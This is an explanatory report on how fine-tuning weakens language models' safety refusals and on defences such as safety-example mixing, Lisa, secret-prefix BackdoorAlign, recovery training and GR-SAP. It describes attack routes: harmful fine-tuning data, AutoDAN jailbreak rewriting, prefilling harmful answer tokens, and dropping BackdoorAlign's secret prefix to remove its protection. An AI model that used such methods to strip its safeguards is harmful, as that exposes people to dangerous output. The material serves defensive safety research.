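# Fixed safety examples, global constraints and data filtering for keeping language models safe during fine-tuning

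## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular job, such as solving school mathematics problems or turning questions into database queries. A developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to produce similar answers. The model has usually already had safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with things like malware and fraud. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove these refusals, sometimes even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

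Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents. The share of harmful test requests that received answers graded most harmful rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless instructions, did less damage but still raised that share, from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent with Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent with Dolly.

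Researchers have since proposed many ways to preserve a model's refusals while it learns a new task. Comparing them requires a few definitions and some care, because papers that appear to measure the same thing often measure different things.

### Aligned models

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to refuse any requests, so developers train it further before release. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two common techniques for this further training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for the kind of answer that human raters preferred, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

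In this report, an *aligned model* is one that has gone through such a stage and refuses harmful requests before anyone fine-tunes it. The term covers only refusal behaviour, not the wider question of whether a system's aims match anyone's intentions.

### What fine-tuning minimises

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, and let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning looks for weights that make the example answers probable. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write the objective as

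$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the task data, meaning the examples of the new job. The quantity in brackets is the *loss* on one example. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so this loss is a sum over tokens, and each token costs $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. A token at probability 0.9 costs 0.11, one at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.001 costs 6.9.

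This formula includes only the task data. If the task is mathematics, no term increases when the model stops refusing harmful requests. A training run can therefore reach a very low loss and leave the model unsafe, without any sign of this in the training log.

The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Each step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient, computed on a small batch of examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*.

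Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Many developers instead use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can represent the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices. If each is 16 entries wide, training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. LoRA is meant to save memory and money, but it also affects how fast refusals disappear during fine-tuning.

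### Measuring safety and its side effects

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely, so lower is safer. The term comes from research on attacks but is also used when nobody is attacking the model. Most of the figures below use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote based on the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, with 30 instructions for each of 11 categories.

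A classifier or a second language model then judges each answer, and results from different judges are not interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues, who use a classifier called HarmBench, report an ASR of 0.015 (1.5 per cent) for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge and report 6.2 per cent for the same model. Such a large gap before fine-tuning is a good reason not to compare small differences between papers.

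A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so researchers also measure the *false-refusal rate*, the share of harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 52.8 per cent and a false-refusal rate of 4.7 per cent for a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model after plain fine-tuning (fine-tuning without any protection) on partly unsafe data. A protective method has to lower the ASR without raising the false-refusal rate, while preserving *utility*, the model's performance on the task it was fine-tuned for.

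One more measure appears in many of the protective methods. The *KL divergence* expresses how far one model's probabilities for the next word differ from another's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose that after a harmful prompt, the aligned model gives probability 0.9 to a word that opens a refusal and 0.1 to a word that opens a compliant answer, while the fine-tuned model gives 0.5 to each. With $p$ as the aligned model and $q$ as the fine-tuned one, the divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Identical probabilities give zero. The divergence measures any change, harmful or not, so it also increases when a model learns to lay out its algebra differently.

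### Harmless data and data with harmful examples in it

Research on this problem considers two settings. In the first, the task data are harmless and the developer wants only a better model, so any loss of safety is accidental. In the second, the task data contain harmful examples, meaning harmful requests paired with answers that comply, which may have been included through carelessness or malice. Zhang and colleagues describe a malicious case in which an attacker uploads a dataset to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The attacker controls only the dataset, while the company controls the model, the loss and the training procedure.

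A company may be able to defend a model by finding and deleting harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, but a dataset of ordinary mathematics problems has no obvious examples to delete.

Zhang and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning in both settings on three open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights each. Their harmful set has 100 pairs from Qi and colleagues. The mathematics set is GSM8K, with 7,473 worked school problems, and the code set pairs plain-language questions with database queries. The ASR after five epochs was as follows.

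| Model | Before | 100 harmful pairs | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.015 | 0.955 | 0.076 | 0.285 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.236 | 0.985 | 0.294 | 0.345 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.121 | 0.988 | 0.145 | 0.270 |

(The paper also gives 0.218 for Qwen on code in another of its tables, without explaining the difference.)

The Llama figures would mean about 5 unsafe answers to 330 prompts before training, and about 315, 25 and 94 after it. The harmful set does by far the most damage, although it is much the smallest. At the paper's batch size of 64, five epochs on its 100 examples take about ten training steps, while five epochs of mathematics take nearly 600 and raise the ASR by six percentage points.

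The harmful training also leaves no obvious signs on other tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama model scored 0.685 before training on the harmful pairs and 0.681 after. Zhang and colleagues also trained it on mathematics and harmful pairs together. Its accuracy on the mathematics test was 0.849, the same as after training on the mathematics data alone, so a customer who checked only that score would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded. But the ASR was 0.974. If the combined set is the two sets joined, harmful pairs make up about 1.3 per cent of it.

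Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety less than this, but more than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, longer training raises the ASR, even in protected models. After 20 epochs, the Llama model's ASR reached 0.145 when trained on mathematics and 0.450 when trained on code. Second, the table covers only harmful requests put plainly. When Zhang and colleagues used AutoDAN, a program that rewrites a request to get round a model's refusals, the ASR of the code-trained Llama model was 0.615, compared with 0.020 before fine-tuning.

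### How much damage can harmless data do?

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened safety training much more than Zhang and colleagues had found. They fully fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100 examples from Alpaca, and its ASR rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. Additional safety training beforehand did not reliably prevent this. The ASR of a version trained on 256 extra safety examples rose from zero to 85.7 per cent, and that of a version trained on 10,000 rose from zero to 59.6 per cent.

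The training details suggest a more limited conclusion than that any harmless data will badly damage any model's safety training. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times that of Zhang and colleagues and a batch size of 20 instead of 64. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally do more harm to safety. The full fine-tuning run also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25 expected from guessing on a four-choice test. A developer would reject a model with that final score regardless of its safety.

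The LoRA results are more realistic. After LoRA training on the same 100 examples, the ASR was 2.4 per cent, slightly below where it had started, and MMLU barely moved. After 5,000 examples, the ASR was 44.8 per cent and MMLU was still 65.3, so the model remained usable but answered almost half of the harmful requests put to it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a much lower ASR of 9.1 per cent after the same training on 5,000 examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore make a model less safe, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the data, the amount of training and the training recipe. All of these models are small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues list much larger ones as an open question.

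Fine-tuning does not seem to erase what the safety training taught. Guo and colleagues found that training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero in models damaged by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They also forced each answer to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", with no further training. This cut the ASR from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the version with 256. According to them, the model can still recognise a harmful request, but the late stages of its computation no longer turn that recognition into a refusal.

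In a further experiment, offered as causal evidence, they copied the aligned model's internal state at the final layer into the fine-tuned model, at the first word of the answer, and recovered 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. This is limited evidence, because little remains after the final layer except to convert the internal state into word probabilities, so almost any difference in behaviour would carry across. The recovery from only ten examples is better evidence that some of the safety training survives fine-tuning.

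### Gradient conflict

Learning mathematics can affect a model's refusals. The usual explanation is that both depend on the same weights, and some changes that help with one hurt the other.

A *safety example* pairs a harmful prompt with a safe answer. The loss on it, called the safety loss, is computed exactly as for a task example and is low when the model is likely to refuse. The task loss and the safety loss each have a gradient, and *gradient conflict* occurs when the training step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss. The idea comes from work on training one model for several tasks at once. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity, a measure of how far their directions agree, is negative.

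Consider a model with only two weights. At some moment in training its task gradient is (3, 1) and its safety gradient is (−1, 2). To get the inner product, multiply the matching entries and add:

$$3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = -1$$

A step of size 0.1 down the task gradient changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). The task loss falls by about 1.0. The change in the safety loss is about

$$(-1)\times(-0.3) + 2\times(-0.1) = 0.3 - 0.2 = +0.1$$

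Lowering the second weight reduces both losses. Lowering the first reduces the task loss but raises the safety loss, and here that rise is larger than the reduction from lowering the second weight. In general, a small step changes the safety loss by about $-\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients, so safety gets worse when the inner product is negative. If the safety gradient had been (1, 2), the inner product would have been 5, and the same step would have lowered the safety loss by about 0.5.

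The conflict in this example is slight, with a cosine similarity of about −0.14 (−1 means directly opposed and 0 means at right angles). But a training run takes hundreds of steps, and the losses in safety can add up.

Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity at each step while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On harmful data the two gradients were strongly opposed. On mathematics and code they were also opposed most of the time, but the similarity oscillated around zero, and when it was positive the task step should strengthen refusals. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which proposes a different defence, also reports a negative inner product between the user's gradient and the safety gradient in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. These results fit the ASR figures fairly well, since safety collapses rapidly on harmful data, where the opposition is steady, and erodes slowly on harmless data,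 where it is intermittent.

Guo and colleagues dispute that conflict is the main cause. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient resembled the gradient from a set of harmful examples, then fine-tuned the Llama model on the 100 that resembled it least. This model should have stayed safe if conflict were necessary for the damage, but its attack success rate was 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 examples picked at random. Picking the examples with other researchers' ranking method gave 66.7 per cent. For the version of the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, that method did worse than random choice, at 70.6 per cent compared with 63.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that ordinary drift in the weights is enough to cause it.

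The experiment shows that low conflict, measured in these ways, does not guarantee safety, which is a real problem for anyone who hopes to make fine-tuning safe just by avoiding conflicting examples. It is weaker evidence that those runs were free of conflict, because an example can look unlike harmful training data and still make the model less likely to refuse, and a ranking made before training cannot account for how gradients change as the weights change. Guo and colleagues also used the harsh recipe described above, in which almost any choice of data might have done damage.

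### Three families of protection

Methods that intervene during fine-tuning fall roughly into three families, following Chen and colleagues' division. The first trains on safety examples alongside the task, typically a *fixed safety set* that someone chooses once before training and uses unchanged for every task. The second imposes a *global constraint*, which limits how far or in which direction the model may change, regardless of which task examples drive the change. Many constraints on direction rely on a *safety subspace*, a small set of directions thought to carry most of the safety behaviour. The third uses *one-sided filtering*, which removes task examples or reduces their weight according to a risk score, while the safety signal behind the score stays fixed.

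Chen and colleagues drew this division to present an alternative to all three families. Their own survey of the field sorts methods differently, by whether they act on the data, the training steps or the finished model. The three families leave out repairs to a finished model and attempts to harden a model before fine-tuning begins.

The families also overlap. Lisa, a method from 2024, alternates between safety examples and task data and also penalises large changes from the model's earlier weights. Zhang and colleagues' SPF needs a single safety example, but uses it only to work out which directions of change to block. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the conflicting part of the task gradient and then adds the safety gradient. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses the geometry of conflicting gradients to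 choose training data instead of to correct training steps. Chen and colleagues' DualSelect draws on every family. It selects safety examples to suit the task, filters the task data against them and corrects each training step.

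## How does mixing in a fixed set of safety examples work?

Plain fine-tuning computes its loss only on the task data, so the simplest remedy is to add a second loss term computed on a fixed set of safety examples. The main versions of this idea date from 2023 and 2024, and Zhang and colleagues still used four of them as baselines in 2026.

### The weighted objective

Zhang and colleagues write all four methods as versions of one objective:

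$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x_s)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\right]$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful prompt and $y_s$ its safe answer, while $x_u$ and $y_u$ are a prompt and answer from the task data. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model gets plain fine-tuning, and at 1 it trains only on safety examples.

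The weight also affects the direction of each training step, because the gradient of the combined loss is $\alpha g_s + (1-\alpha) g_u$, where $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_u$ the task gradient. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the task gradient was (3, 1) and the safety gradient was (−1, 2). A step of size 0.1 then has these approximate effects:

| $\alpha$ | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
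|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | (2.6, 1.1) | −0.89 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | (2.2, 1.2) | −0.78 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Safety stops getting worse once $\alpha$ passes one sixth, but the model learns the task more slowly. A different task would have a different gradient and therefore a different threshold, which is one reason a fixed weight can fail.

The effect of the safety examples also varies during training. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for a token in a safety example has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.01 when the model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 when the probability has fallen to 0.5. Safety examples therefore have little effect while the model is very likely to refuse, and a stronger effect as refusals become less likely.

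Many developers set $\alpha$ only indirectly, by choosing how many safety examples to include. For example, averaging over a batch with 16 safety examples and 64 others gives $\alpha = 0.2$.

### Plain mixing

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested the simplest version, which later papers call SafeInstr or SafeTune. They randomly chose 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke harmful answers from a model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a safe answer to each question, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rephrased the questions as instructions, so a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide.

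Bianchi and colleagues then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and used LoRA to train three models on the combined data for four epochs. Without safety examples, the LLaMA model with seven billion weights gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness scores, which came from a model trained to predict human ratings, began to fall with 100 safety examples. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, about 2 to 5 per cent of the combined data, were enough for a large reduction.

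General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2 without safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with misplaced caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on examples phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions, so learning to refuse one kind of wording did not fully carry over to another.

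These models had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse. Preserving an aligned model's refusals is a different problem, especially when the task data contain harmful examples.

### Lisa: alternating between the datasets

A company that sells fine-tuning has to protect the model again for every customer, so each training step on safety examples adds to its costs. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the number of these steps small. They first alternated between a block of steps on safety examples and a block on the customer's data.

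In their experiments, they first safety-trained Llama-2-7B on safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples. Ten per cent of these were harmful, and the rest came from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that the BeaverTails moderation model flags as unsafe.

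Plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51.6. Alternating 500 safety steps with 500 task steps lowered it to 46.0, but alternating 100 safety steps with 900 task steps lowered it only to 48.4. Huang and colleagues suggest that during a long block of task training, the weights drift too far towards a point that suits only the task.

Lisa counters this drift with a penalty on the distance from the place where the last block ended. One cycle works as follows.

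1. Save the current weights as $w_t$. Train for $K_1$ steps on the safety examples, minimising $f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$, where $f$ is the safety loss.
2. Save the result as $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$. Train for $K_2$ steps on the task data, minimising $h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1} \rVert^2$, where $h$ is the task loss.
3. Start the next cycle from the new weights.

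The double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient is $\rho$ times the displacement, so it pulls harder the further the weights have moved from the saved point. The saved point changes with every block, so the weights can still move a long way over a full training run. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough $\rho$, training settles where the safety and task gradients cancel. This balance between the two losses does not guarantee that the model refuses harmful requests.

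With 100 safety steps to every 900 task steps and $\rho = 1$, Lisa's harmful score was 40.2, compared with 49.0 for alternation alone in the same set of runs. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed close to 95 per cent. Plain fine-tuning without harmful examples gave a harmful score of 34.6, so Lisa prevented about two thirds of the increase that the harmful examples caused. Lisa scored 34.9 on the clean data, which was no improvement over plain fine-tuning.

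Much of the protection seems to come from the penalty. A run with the penalty but no safety examples had an even lower harmful score, 32.3, although its accuracy fell to 87.3 per cent. Restraining the weights can also lower accuracy on harder tasks. On school mathematics, Lisa lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 22.1 to 17.9 per cent, but raised a Mistral model's from 24.3 to 28.0 per cent. The method took about 8 per cent longer than plain fine-tuning for the same number of steps.

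### BackdoorAlign: a secret prefix

*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for protecting a model using very few safety examples. The method, usually shortened to BackdoorAlign, is adapted from backdoor attacks, in which someone adds a few examples with an unusual trigger phrase to a large training set. The model learns to react to the trigger and behaves normally without it. BackdoorAlign uses a trigger to produce refusals instead.

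1. The company generates a secret prefix of 150 random tokens.
2. It puts this prefix at the start of every safety example, before the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). It leaves the customer's examples unchanged.
3. It fine-tunes the model on both sets together.
4. When people use the finished model, the company adds the prefix to every conversation, whether or not the request is harmful.

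In the common objective, the safety term becomes $-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid t, x_s)$, where $t$ is the secret prefix. The customer's data never contain the prefix, so harmful examples in those data do not teach the model to comply when the prefix is present.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm, to the 100 harmful pairs from the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

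| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Harmful pairs only | 94.9 | 75.6 |
| Plain mixing with 11 safety examples | 34.9 | 60.0 |
| The same 11 examples with the secret prefix | 3.6 | 14.9 |

Two further tests with the Llama model show that the protection depends on the model having learned to link the prefix with refusing. When Wang and colleagues left the prefix out at inference, the ASR of the BackdoorAlign model rose to 26.2 per cent. When they added the prefix to prompts for the model trained with plain mixing, which had not been trained on it, the ASR barely changed, at 33.1 per cent.

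The method also worked when the fine-tuning data was harmless. With 55 safety examples added to 1,000 conversations and their summaries, the ASR was 0.7 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent after plain fine-tuning. The summary quality score fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.45.

BackdoorAlign suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, because anyone who can run the weights directly can leave out the prefix and remove most of the protection. The prefix also has to stay secret, since a customer who guessed it could include it in harmful training examples and break its link to safe responses. This is one reason to use random tokens rather than a readable sentence. Random tokens also worked better, with an attack success rate of 3.6 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for a readable prompt of similar length about being helpful and harmless.

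### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first words of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the version of the model without safety training to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent.

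Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases. Its safety training had mostly changed how answers begin and did little to stop a harmful answer once it had started.

A small calculation shows why this is a weakness. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful first word to 0.001, but the rest of the harmful answer still has a probability of 0.9 once that word is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of only 0.0009. But if something makes the first word likely, the rest will usually follow. Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly makes the first word likely, because it changes the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. In one run, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six training steps.

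Qi, Panda and colleagues therefore built safety examples from three parts: a harmful prompt $x_s$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $y_s$. The model sees the prompt and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and trains to continue with the refusal:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x_s, h_{\le k})$$

In half the cases $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary safety example. In the other half, $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100, so the text breaks off partway through a harmful answer and turns abruptly into a refusal. People would rarely write such text, so ordinary safety data do not cover it.

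The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these triplets with $\alpha = 0.2$. For the other term, they used harmless Alpaca prompts with the model's own original answers, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. After training, attacks that supplied five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded in 2.8 per cent of cases, and those that supplied 40 tokens succeeded in 4.5 per cent, down from 57.0. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in a comparison of general answer quality fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

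All of this happened before any fine-tuning for a task. When Qi, Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on harmless datasets, it lost less of its safety than the original model did. Fine-tuning on harmful datasets could still make it unsafe, though the attack success rate was lower than the original model's in several cases.

Zhang and colleagues call the method DeepAlign, and their formula for it mixes the recovery examples with the task data during fine-tuning. But elsewhere they describe DeepAlign as a different method from the same 2024 paper, one that limits changes to the first few tokens, so it is unclear which method produced their DeepAlign results.

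### Where the safety examples come from

Many researchers assemble safety examples from public collections of harmful prompts. Qi, Panda and colleagues took most of their 256 prompts from the same Anthropic dataset that Bianchi and colleagues had used. The original Llama model wrote the refusals, and a copy with its safety training removed wrote the harmful answers. Wang and colleagues took their 11 safety questions from the same benchmark as their test questions. No question appeared in both sets, but the safety examples covered exactly the same categories of harm as the test, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

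An obvious alternative is to reuse the data that the developer used to align the model. Huang and colleagues could do this because they had done the safety training themselves. A company fine-tuning its own model could too, but outsiders usually cannot. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) point out in *GR-SAP* that developers rarely publish these data, even when they publish the model's weights. Of the four models in their study, only OLMo 2 came with its training data.

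### GR-SAP: examples from the model itself

Fang and colleagues have the model write the safety examples itself. Their four-step method, released in March 2026, adapts *generative replay*, in which a model generates imitations of its old training data and trains on them while learning something new.

1. **Generate.** The model writes prompts on a range of safety topics and then answers them.
2. **Filter.** The researchers discard near-duplicates, prompts that are off the topic, and prompts whose wording the model finds unusually predictable or unpredictable.
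3. **Revise.** A separate guardrail model, trained to detect unsafe answers, flags the failures. Safe answers replace them.
4. **Mix.** Safety examples make up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Half of them are revised failures, if there are enough, and half are prompts that the model had already answered safely.

The theoretical case for this starts from a standard identity about the KL divergence. Let $p$ describe the original safety data and $q$ the generated data, each consisting of prompts $x$ and answers $y$:

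$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x,y) \,\|\, q(x,y)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x) \,\|\, q(x)) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, q(y \mid x))\right]$$

The term with $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ measures how far the original prompts differ from the generated ones. The remaining term compares the original answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. Fang and colleagues argue that both terms are small because alignment has already trained the model to imitate the original answers. They could check this only on OLMo 2. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated prompts scored 0.455 against the originals and the generated answers scored 0.646. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for prompts and 0.244 for answers. The generated data are closer to the originals than the public datasets are, but the generated prompts still differ considerably from the original ones.

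Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned the four models on five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a guardrail model flagged as unsafe, averaged over the tasks. Aegis is another public safety dataset.

| Model | No safety examples | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
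| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | – | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | – | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | – | 13.68 |

GR-SAP lowered the harmful score of every model and did about as well as the original data on OLMo 2. That comparison is not very demanding, because OLMo 2 gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts even without safety examples. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, fell from 82.4 to 73.1 per cent.

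The BeaverTails examples made three of the four models much less safe, which shows that poor safety examples can be worse than none. Fang and colleagues blame noisy, unverified answers. Huang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. The model they had aligned on BeaverTails had a harmful score of about 34 even after fine-tuning on clean data, although they used different test prompts and a different judge.

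For Llama 3, most of the benefit of GR-SAP came from the revised answers. The harmful score was 6.28 with no safety examples and 5.91 with the raw generated examples. Filtering out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58. The model was therefore learning to refuse requests it had previously answered, as well as rehearsing its old safety training. The guardrail model's classifications determined which requests it learned to refuse.

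That judgement is sometimes debatable. In one example, Fang and colleagues treat it as a failure when Llama 3 agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, but many writers would disagree. Neither of their main measures, harmful score and task accuracy, would show whether the revised answers had also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Adding more safety examples did not always help. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of these examples from 10 to 30 per cent, Llama 3's harmful score on one set of adversarial prompts rose from 0.86 to 8.07 after training on school mathematics. They suggest that the extra data added noise. Another possible cause is a shortage of revised answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the generated answers were unsafe to begin with, so a larger set would have to rely more on unrevised ones.

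## Why does safety still erode when safety examples are mixed in?

Mixing safety examples into the task data usually slows the decline in refusals without stopping it. A weight on the safety examples that works for one task can be wrong for another, and even a well-chosen weight protects less as training goes on. The average loss on the safety examples can also stay low while the model does very badly on a few of them. Adding more safety examples to compensate tends to make the model refuse harmless requests.

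### No single weight suits every task

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $\alpha$ in the common objective while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: solving school mathematics problems, writing database queries, summarizing conversations and detecting toxic prompts. For each task, they looked for the range of weights that let the model learn the task well while limiting the loss of safety. The ranges differed greatly, and some barely overlapped. Database queries had a fairly wide range, while mathematics had a narrow one, outside which safety fell sharply. A company that used one weight for every customer would therefore get poor results for some of them.

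The gradients help to explain this. Suppose the task gradient $g_u$ conflicts with the safety gradient $g_s$, and write $c = -g_s \cdot g_u$ for the size of the conflict. A small training step avoids raising the safety loss only if

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{c}{c + \lVert g_s \rVert^2}$$

In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the safety gradient was (−1, 2) and the threshold was one sixth. If a different task had the gradient (3, −1), $c$ and $\lVert g_s \rVert^2$ would both be 5, and $\alpha$ would have to be at least one half.

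The threshold also changes during training, because the safety gradient is small when the model is very likely to refuse. Halving the length of the safety gradient in the first example raises the threshold from 0.17 to 0.29. A fixed weight of 0.2 would then be too small, and refusals would weaken until the safety gradient grew enough to balance the task gradient.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026; a different group from Zhang and colleagues) held the share of safety examples constant and varied the task. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven harmless tasks, adding one randomly chosen example from the Aegis safety dataset for every 100 task examples. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for five of the tasks, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts.

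| Task | No safety examples | 1 per cent Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| School mathematics | 31.0 | 5.4 |
| Medical questions | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| Programming | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Translation into Chinese | 14.0 | 12.0 |

The same share of safety examples prevented about nine tenths of the unsafe answers on the pronoun task, but only a quarter on programming and a seventh on translation. These results do not show whether programming and translation needed more safety examples or different ones. They also seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that code was relatively forgiving, but one study used database queries and the other general programming, so even a weight chosen for "code" might not suit both.

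### Longer training wears the protection down

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for up to 20 epochs with each of the four mixing methods. Its ASR before fine-tuning was 0.015.

| Method | Harmful data, 5 epochs | Harmful data, 20 epochs | Code, 5 epochs | Code, 20 epochs | Mathematics, 5 epochs | Mathematics, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.450 | 0.076 | 0.145 |
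| Plain mixing (SafeTune) | 0.254 | 0.647 | 0.200 | 0.385 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| Lisa | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.148 | 0.324 | 0.042 | 0.119 |
| BackdoorAlign | 0.100 | 0.463 | 0.126 | 0.289 | 0.034 | 0.090 |
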